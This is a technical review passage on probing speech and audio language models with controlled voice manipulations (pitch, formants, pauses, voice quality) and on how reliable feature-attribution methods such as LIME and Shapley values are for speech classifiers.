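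The shape of the curve helps identify why the output changes. A steady rise or fall suggests that the model tracks the property. If the probability falls on both sides of the original value, the model may be responding to unusual or damaged audio. A sudden change at the smallest step suggests that the processing itself affects the output.

The recording "It's really romantic" may be a case of this last kind. Lowering the pitch by only half a semitone cut the probability of "happy" from 0.95 to 0.33, and lowering it by 5 semitones cut it to 0.02. Half a semitone is about 3%, or 6 Hz for a 200 Hz voice, yet it produced two thirds of the total fall. Raising the pitch involves the same processing and lowered the probability by only 0.26 on average, which counts against a pure artifact. But a higher pitch could also have made the voice sound happier and partly offset the effect of the processing,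 so the curve alone is not enough to separate these explanations.

### Changing F0 and formants in a two-by-two design

Response curves for F0 and for formants show what each does by itself. To find out whether they work together, a researcher can make four versions of each recording. Take recordings of men saying sentences like "I have become a student", and suppose a translation model writes the feminine form in these percentages of cases. The numbers are invented:

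| | Original formants | Raised formants |
|---|---|---|
| Original F0 | 8% | 45% |
| Raised F0 | 20% | 78% |

Raising F0 adds 12 percentage points with the original formants (20 − 8) and 33 with the raised ones (78 − 45), an average of 22.5 points. Raising the formants adds 37 points with the original F0 (45 − 8) and 58 with the raised one (78 − 20), an average of 47.5 points.

The interaction is the difference between the two effects of F0, 33 − 12 = 21 points. The two effects of the formants differ by the same amount, 58 − 37 = 21. In this example, F0 has a larger effect when the formants also suggest a woman's voice.

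On the same model, raising only F0 with PSOLA would produce a 12-point effect, and the researcher might conclude that pitch hardly matters. A pitch shifter that also raised the formants could produce an effect of up to 70 points (78 − 8), all of which would appear to come from pitch. The four versions show that 12 of these points come from F0 alone, 37 from the formants alone and 21 from their interaction.

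The size of an interaction depends on the scale. In percentage points, the effect of F0 is 2.75 times as large with raised formants. Raising F0 multiplies the odds (the number of feminine outputs for each masculine one) by 2.9 with the original formants and by 4.3 with the raised ones, which is a smaller difference. Percentages close to 0 or 100 can't move much further toward those limits, so both scales are worth reporting.

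The comparison between 22.5 and 47.5 also depends on how much the researcher changed each property. Praat's factors, about 1.8 for pitch and 1.1 for formants, are reasonable because each roughly matches the typical difference between men and women. Raising F0 by a factor of only 1.2 would probably make pitch look less important. A larger grid, like the nine voices in the Dutch hearing experiment, would show how the results depend on these choices.

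The researcher should also run the experiment in reverse, lowering the F0 and formants of women's voices, because a model with a masculine default may need strong evidence to produce feminine forms and very little to switch back to masculine ones. If coverage falls in one of the four versions, the percentages may describe different sets of sentences.

### Checking the manipulation

A two-by-two design is only informative if raising F0 leaves the formants unchanged and shifting the formants leaves F0 unchanged, so the researcher has to measure the altered recordings. Li and colleagues did this when they tested which vocal features affected a probe for pain. They altered 24 recordings from different speakers and measured how much the intended feature and the other acoustic features changed. They expressed each change in standard deviations of that feature within a speaker's own recordings,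 which makes changes in different features comparable.

They accepted a setting if it moved the intended feature by between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations. The table gives some of the accepted settings and the largest unintended change each one caused:

| Manipulation | Intended shift | Largest unintended shift | Feature that shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 decibels more energy at high frequencies | 0.89 | 1.46 | Overall shape of the spectrum |
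| 1 decibel louder | 0.71 | 1.23 | Rate of spectral change in unvoiced sounds |
| Speech 1.35 times as fast | 0.78 | 2.53 | Loudness of the quieter parts |
| Pauses 1.75 times as long | 0.77 | 4.12 | Slope of the spectrum in unvoiced sounds |

In all four cases, some other feature moved more than the intended one, partly because the features overlap. The first two unintended changes, for example, follow almost automatically from the intended ones. The table also shows the worst result among dozens of features. Still, shifts of 2.5 and 4.1 standard deviations are large, and Li and colleagues kept the settings that caused them. They did drop jitter, shimmer and breathiness (measures of roughness and noise in the voice), because the manipulation too often failed to change them.

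A second check, also used in the Dutch hearing experiment, is null resynthesis, which means running the recording through the same software with the change set to zero. Even human listeners can notice the effects of processing alone. In Drugman and Dutoit's test, listeners slightly preferred the other method to PSOLA for women's voices even when neither had changed the pitch. The altered recordings should therefore be compared with the null version, not the untouched original. In the two-by-two design, the version with original F0 and formants should also be a null resynthesis.

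For some tools, a setting that should change nothing is too weak a test of whether processing itself affects the results. A phase vocoder that stretches a recording by a factor of 1, for example, returns almost exactly the same sound. A round trip, such as raising the pitch by one semitone and then lowering it by one, is a stronger test because it returns the recording's properties roughly to where they started but leaves the artifacts of real processing. Li and colleagues used both kinds of test and attributed an apparent effect of speech rate to resynthesis.

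The words must also remain intelligible. Pastor and colleagues found that the probability of "increase" fell sharply when they shortened "Turn up the bedroom heat" to 55% of its length, and they suspect that the first words had become hard to make out. Running a separate speech recognizer on the original and altered recordings would test this. Zhou and Wu ran this check on their generated voices and found that at least 99.4% of recordings kept the intended words in every combination of system and request they analysed. However, a correct transcript doesn't guarantee that every word is intelligible, because a recognizer can fill in a damaged word from its context.

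The altered voice should stay within the range of natural speech. Li and colleagues tested their probe with a pitch shift of only 1 semitone, about as much as a speaker's own pitch varies between recordings. A study of gender needs larger shifts because it has to cover the differences between speakers, and some of the resulting combinations of F0 and formants will be rare among real people. If the model makes more recognition errors on these voices or more often writes neither gendered form, part of the interaction between pitch and formants could come from the voices being unusual and not from how the model combines the two.

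## Experiments with altered voices in speech recognition and audio language models

Several recent experiments keep the words fixed and alter the voice in the audio given to a speech recognizer or an audio language model. Few change one property of the voice at a time. Some replace the whole voice, and others change several cues together. The most detailed experiment, a study of sarcasm, is in the second group.

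### Pitch and pauses in sarcasm detection

In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked two audio language models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, whether remarks were sarcastic. They used 1,202 English remarks from sitcoms and 2,705 Mandarin remarks from televised stand-up comedy, and about half of each set were sarcastic. The models received a transcript, the audio, or both. In some conditions, a filter removed frequencies above 300 Hz from the audio, leaving the pitch and rhythm but making the words unrecognizable.

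Adding the full audio to the transcript made Qwen3-Omni more likely to label remarks sarcastic. In English, the share of all remarks that were sincere but labelled sarcastic rose by 9.8 percentage points, and the share that were sarcastic but missed fell by 7.5 points. In Mandarin, the changes were 8.6 and 9.7 points. Audio therefore improved this model's detection of real sarcasm, although the paper's abstract states that audio does not help detect it. Qwen2.5-Omni's errors in English hardly changed.

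Chen and colleagues then measured 66 acoustic features and compared the false positives with sincere remarks that the models had classified correctly. The false positives had higher pitch in both languages. They also had more pauses in English, and longer and less regular ones in Mandarin. These differences were small, between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. Real sarcasm, by contrast, was louder and lower in pitch in English, and in Mandarin it had more total pause time and more rises and falls in pitch. The models therefore seemed to respond to a stereotype of expressive speech.

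To test this, the researchers took sincere remarks that the models had classified correctly and gave them the acoustic profile of the false positives. They raised F0 by 8.8%, about 1.5 semitones, with PSOLA, which leaves the formants roughly in place. They also made the English pauses 1.49 times as long, and in Mandarin they made the longest pause 1.27 times as long and the pauses less even.

After these changes, the Qwen models classified 34–61% of the English remarks and 19–41% of the Mandarin ones as sarcastic, depending on the model and condition. Applying the opposite change to the original false positives corrected 30–56% of them. The changes designed for the Qwen models flipped only 5–17% of the answers from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model. New changes based on Gemini's own errors raised its flip rate by up to 21 percentage points, so the cues that matter probably differ between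 models.

Some details of the samples are unclear. The published percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of recordings out of the 95 English and 268 Mandarin ones. Chen and colleagues describe the altered recordings as separate from those that supplied the acoustic profile, but their quality check covers 137 English and 391 Mandarin recordings, the same numbers as the remarks correctly classified in the acoustic comparison.

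### What changed besides pitch

No version of the recordings had only higher pitch or only longer pauses. The results therefore show that the combination affects the models, but not whether one cue caused most of the effect or both were needed.

The stereotype explanation is less secure for pauses than for pitch in English. Lengthening the pauses also lengthens the whole remark, and real sarcasm lasted longer in both languages. In Mandarin, total pause time was the strongest marker of real sarcasm, at 0.80 standard deviations. A model that had correctly learned this marker would also make more errors on the altered recordings. In English, real sarcasm has a lower pitch, whereas the manipulation raised the pitch.

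The English manipulation also differs from the finding that motivated it. The English false positives had more pauses, not longer ones, but Chen and colleagues lengthened the existing pauses because inserting new ones might have sounded unnatural.

The audio processing itself may also have caused errors. The study reports no null resynthesis, which would control for software artifacts. An automatic quality score fell by 0.17 points in Mandarin and by 0.30 points, from 2.88, in English, which also had the higher rate of induced errors. By contrast, *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) scaled F0 by nine factors from 0.5 to 2, including 1.0 to measure the damage from the vocoder alone.

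PSOLA can also alter the roughness of a voice. When Li and colleagues used it to shift pitch by 1 semitone in their study of pain, the variability of jitter, one measure of roughness, changed by about 0.8 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues used a larger shift and did not report this measure.

Qwen3-Omni made the most induced errors in English when it received the transcript with audio filtered at 300 Hz. The researchers suggest that full speech, unlike filtered speech, gives the model a context for interpreting the raised pitch. But the filtered recordings may also have lost energy. If the researchers applied the filter after the pitch shift, any speech with an F0 between about 276 and 300 Hz would have moved above the cutoff and lost its fundamental. Speech with an F0 between 138 and 150 Hz would have lost its second harmonic in the same way.

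The opposite manipulation partly addresses these objections. If the models classified any processed recording as sarcastic, similar processing would not have corrected so many false positives. However, both experiments have the same problem with how the recordings were selected.

### Errors that appear without a manipulation

Chen and colleagues altered only recordings that the models had classified correctly, so the error rate started at zero and could only rise. In the opposite experiment, the models had misclassified every recording at the start, so the error rate could only fall. If a model's answers vary from run to run, some will change in the expected direction even when the audio stays the same.

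Suppose a model never misclassifies half of the sincere remarks, the clear cases, and calls each of the others, the borderline cases, sarcastic in 30% of runs. Selecting remarks that it classifies correctly in two conditions keeps all the clear cases and 49% of the borderline ones, so borderline cases make up about a third of the selection. Running the model once more on the same audio would misclassify about 10% of the selected remarks as sarcastic.

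Variation of this size could not explain error rates of 34–61%, but it could account for much of the 5–17% in Gemini. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the answers changed when they ran the unaltered recordings again. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same file could answer differently about a borderline remark after a tiny, irrelevant change in the audio. A null resynthesis would measure this effect too.

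Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, built such a baseline into their design. They used a speech generator to produce 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten styles, 28,800 recordings in all, and generated another 1,200 as repeats. To test a closed model, they convert its responses to numerical vectors and compute

ψ = D(different voices) − D(repeats)

D is the average distance between the responses to two recordings. The recordings in the first term have the same words and style but different voices, and those in the second differ only because the software generated them separately. The researchers then divide ψ by the corresponding score for a change of words. The result is 0 if the responses depend on the words but not the voice.

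### Male and female voices asking the same questions

Another kind of experiment replaces the entire voice. For *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025) generated 1,151 questions in four male and four female synthetic voices. Six models from the LLaMA-Omni family, which combine Whisper's encoder with a language model, received each question as audio and chose between two written answers. The researchers turned off random sampling, so repeated runs should give the same answer.

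The questions were of three types. In 402, the speaker's gender was irrelevant. One of these asked for a film recommendation, and the options were an action film and a character-driven story. Another 449 offered a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female answer. For example, after "A person moved to my next door", the options were planning a barbecue and exchanging recipes. In the remaining 300, the correct answer depended on the speaker's gender, as in questions about anatomy or the rules of sports competitions.

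Choi and colleagues measured how similar the answers to male and female voices were. For each question, they counted how many male and how many female voices received each answer, and computed

J = Σ min(male count, female count) / Σ max(male count, female count)

The sums run over the possible answers. If the model gives all eight voices the same answer, J is 1. If it gives one voice the other answer, J falls to 3/5. If it gives one answer to every male voice and the other to every female voice, J is 0.

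Average overlap was 0.91–0.95 for questions where gender was irrelevant, 0.87–0.97 for stereotyped questions and 0.83–0.94 for questions where gender mattered. The models therefore made little use of the voice, even when the correct answer depended on it. Studies of their internal states would be needed to tell whether they lacked information about the speaker's gender or had it and failed to use it.

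An overlap below 1 does not prove that gender had an effect, because any two voices may receive different answers. The study does not compare this overlap with the overlap between mixed-gender groups. There are 35 ways to split eight voices into two groups of four, and only one separates the men from the women. If gender matters, that split should have a lower overlap than nearly all the others. Shamsaie and Modarressi use a test of this kind, randomly reassigning whole voices to groups.

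A second score measures the preference for stereotypically male answers. It ranges from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that the model chose male answers more often, averaged over all the voices. The table shows the scores for the stereotyped questions:

| Language model used | Original voices | Gender-neutralized voices | Third option added | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.32 | 0.02 |
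| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.21 | −0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.15 |

With the original voices, every model except the 3B one significantly preferred the male answers. This score does not measure an effect of the voice, because a model that always matched its answer to the speaker's gender would score 0, as would one that answered at random. Voice conversion made the speakers' gender so unclear that two classifiers identified it correctly only 39–59% of the time. The scores hardly changed (second column), which confirms that the preference has little to do with who is speaking.

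The last column gives the results for the original language models, which were given the same questions as text. In five of the six cases, the speech version leaned more towards the male answers. Choi and colleagues infer that Whisper's encoder introduces a male bias, because all the speech models use it. However, the language model's training could also have shifted the preference, since the developers of LLaMA-Omni left Whisper unchanged and trained the language model to work with it. Giving written questions to the trained speech models would help separate the two explanations.

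The researchers caution that a forced choice may prevent a model from expressing uncertainty. When they added the option "Cannot be determined", the score fell in five models and reversed direction in the one based on Llama. Such a preference therefore partly reflects the format of the question. The order of the options also matters. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one model's accuracy on English questions varied by less than 2 percentage points across six combinations of accent and gender, while reversing the options lowered it by 1 to 5.25 points.

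The effect of a speaker's voice may vary between models. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) found that the speaker's gender and accent had almost no effect on Qwen2-Audio's bias scores but significantly affected LLaMA-Omni's.

### Clinical advice and stereotyped topics

In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) tested whether a patient's voice affects medical advice. They generated speech for 170 clinical cases in 36 cloned voices and asked six audio language models whether the patient needed surgery. The largest age difference was in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which recommended surgery in 85.3% of cases with young voices and 73.5% with old ones. Answers differed significantly by age in four models when they answered directly, and in five when they reasoned through a diagnosis first. Differences by gender were smaller and disappeared with reasoning.

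These results reflect the whole voice, and the old voices differed from the young ones in more than apparent age. Their recordings averaged 42.4 seconds, compared with 34.0 for the young voices, and Whisper transcribed 8.9% of their words wrongly, compared with 6.1%. A model might have responded to slower or less clear speech. The study also had only six older speakers, and Tam and Chen kept only speakers whose age and gender were obvious to human raters.

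The study also compares audio with text, but the voice may not be the cause of the differences it found. The 3B model recommended surgery for 97.6% of cases when given the original text, 75.3% when given audio, and 14.8% when given automatic transcripts of the audio, which contain no voice. Small changes in wording can evidently alter its decisions more than any of the voices did.

Emotional expression had little effect on most of the models, but five of the six recognized the emotion in at most 17% of recordings. The result therefore does not show that emotion would have little effect on a model that recognized it.

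Voice experiments with synthetic speech need a further check, because a generator may read different texts in different ways. If it read feminine passages at a higher pitch, for example, an apparent effect of the topic could come from the sound. In their study of gender stereotypes, Liu and colleagues measured all 180 recordings before using them and found no meaningful difference between recordings of the same voice on masculine, neutral and feminine topics.

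When the models named the gender of a given voice, each step from masculine to neutral to feminine content multiplied the odds of the answer "female" by 1.7 to 24, depending on the model. The stereotype also affected the pronouns in one-sentence summaries, although nobody had asked the models to choose pronouns by voice or topic. When the voice and the stereotype conflicted, Kimi-Audio always followed the voice in English and Spanish but made errors in 55% of cases in Mandarin.

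Liu and colleagues also tested whether feminine content made the models' output voices more feminine, and found no reliable effect. Three of the five models can speak in only one built-in voice, so the test could not have detected a bias in them.

### Accent and vowel length in speech recognition

Speech recognizers make more errors for some groups of speakers, but ordinary recordings do not show whether the speakers' voices cause the extra errors. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025), a small version of Whisper had a word error rate of 11.69% for women and 9.07% for men.

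Researchers first altered pitch mainly to improve speech recognizers, not to explain them. *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023) altered pitch to address gender imbalance and cites earlier work that adjusted F0 to recognize children's speech.

More recently, *Accent Vector* (2026) used synthetic speech to shift an American English accent towards others and transcribed the results with a medium-sized version of Whisper. The word error rate was 5.46% for the British accent and 17.3% for the Spanish one. The paper attributes part of the rise in errors to stronger accents. Yet a separate classifier gave the intended accent an average probability of 56.7% for the British versions and 39.7% for the Spanish ones. The Spanish versions also had a lower predicted naturalness score, 2.86 compared with 3.61, so poorer synthesis may have caused some of the errors.

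*You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) comes closer to testing a single cue. It alters the duration of English vowels in synthetic phrases, using pairs such as those in "beat" and "bit", which differ in length as well as in sound. Human listeners use the length to tell such words apart. Whisper transcribed 72 phrases whose context did not reveal the target word, and its word error rate with the unaltered synthetic voice was 21.4%. Slowing the speech reduced the errors slightly, but the wrong transcriptions were further from the target words. The paper concludes that Whisper does not use duration the way people do.

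### From a whole voice to a single cue

In *Lost in Phonation*, Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025) used one of the narrowest voice manipulations in research on audio language models. They generated 20 prompts in the voices of 148 speakers and converted each recording to normal, breathy and creaky voices, and to one that became creaky towards the end. The software changed how the vocal folds appeared to vibrate while controlling pitch and duration. The normal version went through the same conversion, so that the effect of voice quality could be separated from the effect of processing.

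An emotion classifier chose "calm" and "neutral" more often for breathy voices, and "fearful" and "surprised" less often. The researchers also tested LFM2-Audio, a small audio language model, on open-ended requests such as career advice, and a second language model scored its responses. Voice quality significantly affected 10 of the 12 scores. The direction of these effects is not always clear. The results section links breathy voices to more advice about science careers, but the conclusion links them to caring roles. The researchers had also planned to test a commercial OpenAI system, but dropped it after it identified every speaker as male.

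Even voice quality is a bundle of smaller cues, since a breathy voice has weaker high harmonics and less regular vibration. The experiments therefore differ in how precisely they can locate a cause:

| Experiment | What changed | What an effect would show |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The whole voice | Answers depend on which voice asks |
| Tam and Chen | The whole voice, including pace and clarity | Advice depends on which voice describes the case |
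| *Accent Vector* | Accent and naturalness of the synthesis | One or both affect recognition |
| Chen and colleagues | Pitch, pauses, total length and audio quality | The combination affects judgments of sarcasm |
| Lameris and colleagues | Several features of vocal fold vibration | Voice quality matters when pitch and duration are controlled |
| *You Sound a Little Tense* | Duration | The recognizer is sensitive to timing |

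How much of the voice to alter depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital that wants to know whether older patients would receive different advice should test whole voices, preferably many of them, because real older voices differ from younger ones in several ways at once. Changing only the pitch might not affect the advice, and the hospital could then wrongly conclude that the system treats all patients alike. Narrower manipulations are more useful to a developer who wants to correct the difference and needs to know which cue causes it.

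## How reliable the attributions are

Retraining a model with a different random seed could change which parts of a recording its saliency map highlights. If so, neither the original map nor the new one is a good basis for a general claim about what such models use. Most of the experiments on speech translation examined a single trained copy of each model, so they can't show how often the maps would differ.

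*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from psychological testing. A measurement is reliable if repeating it under similar conditions gives the same answer, and valid if the answer is right. For feature attribution, validity largely means faithfulness. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, a method that always highlighted the loudest part of a recording would produce the same map every time for a given recording, whatever the model used. Similarly, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that a random explanation, drawn once and reused for every input and model, meets three of the paper's conditions for reliability but contains no information about the model.

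### Nine copies of each classifier

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the waveform-based model wav2vec2 with nine random seeds for each of three tasks: identifying a speaker's gender, which of 40 people was speaking, and the intent of a voice command (its action, object and location).

The nine copies behaved almost identically. Accuracy was between 99.0% and 99.9%, and their agreement was at least 0.98 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on the few recordings that at least one copy got wrong (0.36 for gender and 0.52–0.68 for the other tasks).

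The researchers then applied four attribution methods to each copy: two gradient-based methods, Saliency and Integrated Gradients, plus LIME and feature ablation, which silences one piece of the input at a time. Each method scored three versions of the input: the waveform, a spectrogram, and the vectors that wav2vec2's first layers compute from the waveform. Those layers stayed fixed during fine-tuning, so the vectors were the same for all nine copies.

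To compare copies i and j, the researchers took the 20% of features with the highest scores in each recording and computed

agreement = (1/N) Σ |T_i ∩ T_j| / |T_i|

T_i and T_j are the sets of top features for copies i and j, and the sum runs over N recordings. Suppose each recording has ten frames, so the top 20% is two frames. In one recording, copy i ranks frames 3 and 4 highest and copy j ranks frames 4 and 5 highest. They share one frame out of two, which gives 0.5. In another recording, both rank frames 7 and 8 highest, which gives 1. The average is 0.75, whereas shuffled scores would give about 0.2. Only exact matches count, so frames 3 and 4 against frames 5 and 6 would score 0.

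Across the 36 pairs formed by the nine copies, agreement at the finest time resolution was mostly below 0.6. The highest median was about 0.7, for Integrated Gradients on the gender task with wav2vec2's internal vectors as input, but agreement there varied widely between pairs. LIME's agreement was in most cases barely above the shuffled scores.

Adding up the scores within each 20-millisecond frame, or averaging them within each word, helped little, and agreement on the intent tasks still never exceeded 0.6. Agreement became acceptable only on the intent tasks, and only when the researchers silenced whole words instead of combining scores for smaller pieces. No combination of method and input was consistently reliable for gender or speaker identity.

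Shen and colleagues suggest that the scores for very small pieces of audio are tiny and noisy because neighbouring pieces contain much the same information. For example, silencing 10 milliseconds of a vowel leaves the rest audible. Averaging many of these scores across a word may still give mostly noise, whereas silencing the whole word measures its effect directly.

### Noise from the method itself

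LIME tests random combinations of masked pieces, so it can give different answers for the same model and recording. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) measured this variation in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, using a network that detects singing. They cut each excerpt into ten segments and ran LIME five times. The top three segments became fairly stable only with at least 50,000 masked samples. Ten segments can be masked in only 1,024 ways, so testing each combination once would have removed the randomness with fewer model runs. Testing every combination is impossible for a three-second recording cut into 300 pieces.

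Shen and colleagues do not report how many samples LIME used, or how closely repeated runs on one copy agreed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares attributions between text-based language models, includes this check. It repeats the measurement on the same model, and the agreement between the two runs sets a ceiling for agreement between models. Without such a ceiling, LIME's poor results show that it was unreliable at this resolution but are weak evidence about differences between the nine copies.

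The other three methods do not have this problem, since they normally give the same scores each time for the same model and input. Their disagreements must come from differences between the copies, although a slight difference could reorder scores that are all close to zero.

### Whether equally accurate models use the same features

Shen and colleagues assume that copies with the same starting point and nearly the same behaviour use comparable features. If they don't, even a valid method would produce different maps for different copies.

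Research on other kinds of data gives reason for doubt. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on tables and images, varying the initial weights, the order of the data or the random dropout of neurons. They found that networks with similar accuracy could reach the same prediction from different features. However, they inferred this from attribution maps, so some of the apparent differences could be noise. Wav2vec2 copies that share their pretrained weights should also be more alike than networks trained from scratch.

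The assumption is especially doubtful for gender. Every voiced sound carries information about the speaker, so one copy could depend on the first vowels and another on later ones. The same 40 speakers also seem to appear in the training and test recordings, so a copy could learn to recognize individual voices, or even microphones, and associate each with a gender.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, show how much the agreement between models' explanations depends on the task. For each task, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a text classifier and applied a deterministic explanation method to 100 equally accurate copies. The explanations were almost identical when every sentence contained either "John" or "James" and the name determined the category. The average correlation for the second category fell to about 0.7 when that category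 was defined only by the absence of "John".

Location was the least reliable of the intent tasks. Shen and colleagues suspect that this is because the commands contain redundant words. Commands that mention no location could also help explain it. *Explaining Speech Classification Models with Feature Attribution* (Shen, 2025) shows that the correct location label for a command such as "Fetch the newspaper" is "none", so an attribution method has no obvious word to highlight.

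Exchanging maps between copies would help separate real differences from noise. A researcher could silence the regions that copy A's map ranks highest and measure the damage to both A and B, then do the same with B's map. If silencing each map's top regions damages its own copy much more than the other, the copies use different regions. If silencing either map's top regions damages both copies equally, the copies probably depend on the same regions and the maps differ for other reasons.

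High agreement can also be misleading. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods for text are biased toward certain words and positions, and that these biases recur across random seeds. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, about a third of the agreement between models was predictable from the models' answers and the role of each text segment, such as question or passage, without using the segment's text.

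Explanations that cover most of a recording overlap heavily even by chance. In *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*, Wu (2025) compared explanations across speech recognizers. Under the strictest definition of a correct transcript, one method's explanations for Google's recognizer covered 93% of the recording on average and overlapped by 95% with those for another recognizer. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 93%.

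Researchers can also report agreement for each prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) averages the agreement between several models' explanations of the same prediction. When this average was above 0.7, another model agreed 89% of the time, compared with 34% when it was below 0.5. Conti and colleagues examined only one trained copy of their Transformer, so a similar check would be useful for their finding that the word "I" matters most to it.

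### Phonemes with known positions

Testing validity requires recordings in which the important region is known in advance. Wu and colleagues used phoneme recognition on the TIMIT recordings, in which experts have marked each speech sound. They explained a recognizer's output for one sentence read by 630 speakers, and counted how often the segment containing a phoneme was among the top one, three or five segments in the explanation for that phoneme.

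The study compared three versions of LIME. The basic version silences segments anywhere in the recording. LIME-WS silences segments only within a short sliding window, so most of the sentence stays intact in every copy. LIME-TS also uses a sliding window, but it silences equal 70-millisecond pieces instead of the experts' segments.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
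| LIME-WS | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| LIME-TS | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Random ranking | 0–3% | 6–12% | 13–16% |

All three methods did far better than chance, and limiting the perturbation to one window helped. The large advantage of LIME-TS is harder to interpret because nearly 40% of the experts' segments overlap more than one 70-millisecond piece, and Wu and colleagues counted a success if any of these pieces ranked high enough.

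This looser rule probably helped LIME more than it helped the random rankings, which hardly benefited. LIME's errors probably fall close to the phoneme, whereas random errors fall anywhere in the sentence. A piece that includes the end of one sound and the start of the next would therefore turn many of LIME's near misses into successes. Scoring LIME-WS with the same tolerance for neighbouring segments would show how much of the advantage remains.

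The marked segment also only approximates the right answer. Wu gives an example in which silencing an [s] made the recognizer mistake the neighbouring [d] for another sound. The [s] affected the output for [d], so a map that highlighted the [s] would be faithful to the model but still count as an error. The approximation is worse for systems that transcribe whole sentences, because distant words can influence the result.

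### Masked audio unlike the training data

Masking can produce audio unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the masked part was unimportant.

Mishra and colleagues showed that the choice of replacement value can change which segments rank as most important. They explained eight excerpts using five replacements: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average, and noise. In six excerpts, no segment ranked in the top three with all five replacements. The lowest value in the dataset gave unstable results even with 70,000 samples, so it may have caused some of the disagreement.

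To find out which fill was best, they inserted three segments of singing into instrumental excerpts of ten segments. They analysed the 656 excerpts in which the network detected the singing:

| Fill | Found all three sung segments | Found at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |

Choosing three segments at random would find all three in under 1% of cases and at least two in about 18%. The average did best but still missed at least one sung segment in two thirds of the excerpts. Mishra and colleagues point out that the constructed excerpts were unlike the network's training data, which may have lowered all the figures.

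One remedy is to use a fill that appeared in the model's training inputs, as SPES does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of faithfulness, under which a masking test is valid only if the model was trained on masked inputs. Researchers who can't retrain a model can repeat the analysis with several fills and give more weight to regions that rank highly with all of them.

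One way to test attributions is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data and train a new model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes such a benchmark, in which several attribution methods did little better than random rankings. Retraining lets the new model see masked inputs during training, but it takes a lot of compute, and the new model may learn to use features that the original ignored.

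A third option is to replace the region with realistic sound. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces the highlighted part of a recording with normal content and measures how the anomaly detector's response changes. Controlled manipulation is similar for speech because the altered recording still contains a voice. Null resynthesis shows whether the processing alone has an effect.

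### Cues that hide each other

Removing one piece of the input at a time can miss redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier gives "female" a probability of 0.95 if at least one of the words "become" and "student" is intact, and 0.5 if both are missing. Silencing either word alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so each word scores 0, even though silencing both lowers the probability by 0.45.

Masking random combinations of words can reveal the effect, but the result depends on how many words each mask hides. If each word has a 50% chance of being hidden, the average probability is 0.95 when "become" is present and 0.725 when it is missing, a difference of 0.225. If each word has a 5% chance, the difference falls to 0.0225. Both words would then be missing in an average of one copy in 400. With 100 copies, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments on whole transcripts, there would be a 78% chance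 that no copy was missing both words.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit more systematically. To calculate them, we add the words to a silent recording in every possible order and average the change in probability that each word makes. Whichever of the two words comes first raises the probability by 0.45, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.225. An irrelevant word gets 0.

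Calculating exact Shapley values requires a prediction for every combination of words, which means 32 predictions for five words and 1,024 for ten. When the input is divided into hundreds of small pieces, researchers have to rely on a sample of the combinations. Shapley values also depend on what replaces the missing parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that when features are correlated, drawing replacements from a fixed distribution generally gives different values from drawing them from one that takes the remaining input into account. Neighbouring speech sounds are strongly correlated, so this choice generally affects attributions for speech.

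A check that takes less compute is to keep one word and silence everything else. In the example, "student" alone gives 0.95. If removing a word has no effect but keeping only that word is enough, the evidence must also be present elsewhere. Properties of the voice have the same problem. Raising only the pitch may change nothing if the formants are sufficient, so the two-by-two design changes both.

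### Tests that repeat the masking

If a deletion test uses the same fill as the map, it can confirm an artifact. Suppose filling a pause with average energy makes a recognizer add a word that nobody said. The map will give the pause a high score. The deletion test will then fill the pause the same way and produce the same extra word, which will count as evidence that the map is faithful.

The tests of SPES and of the contrastive gender maps, including the flip rates, reuse the masking operation in this way. These tests still provide some evidence, because a map can fail them. In the comparison by Fucci and colleagues, maps made by masking single cells used the same fill as SPES but had much worse deletion scores.

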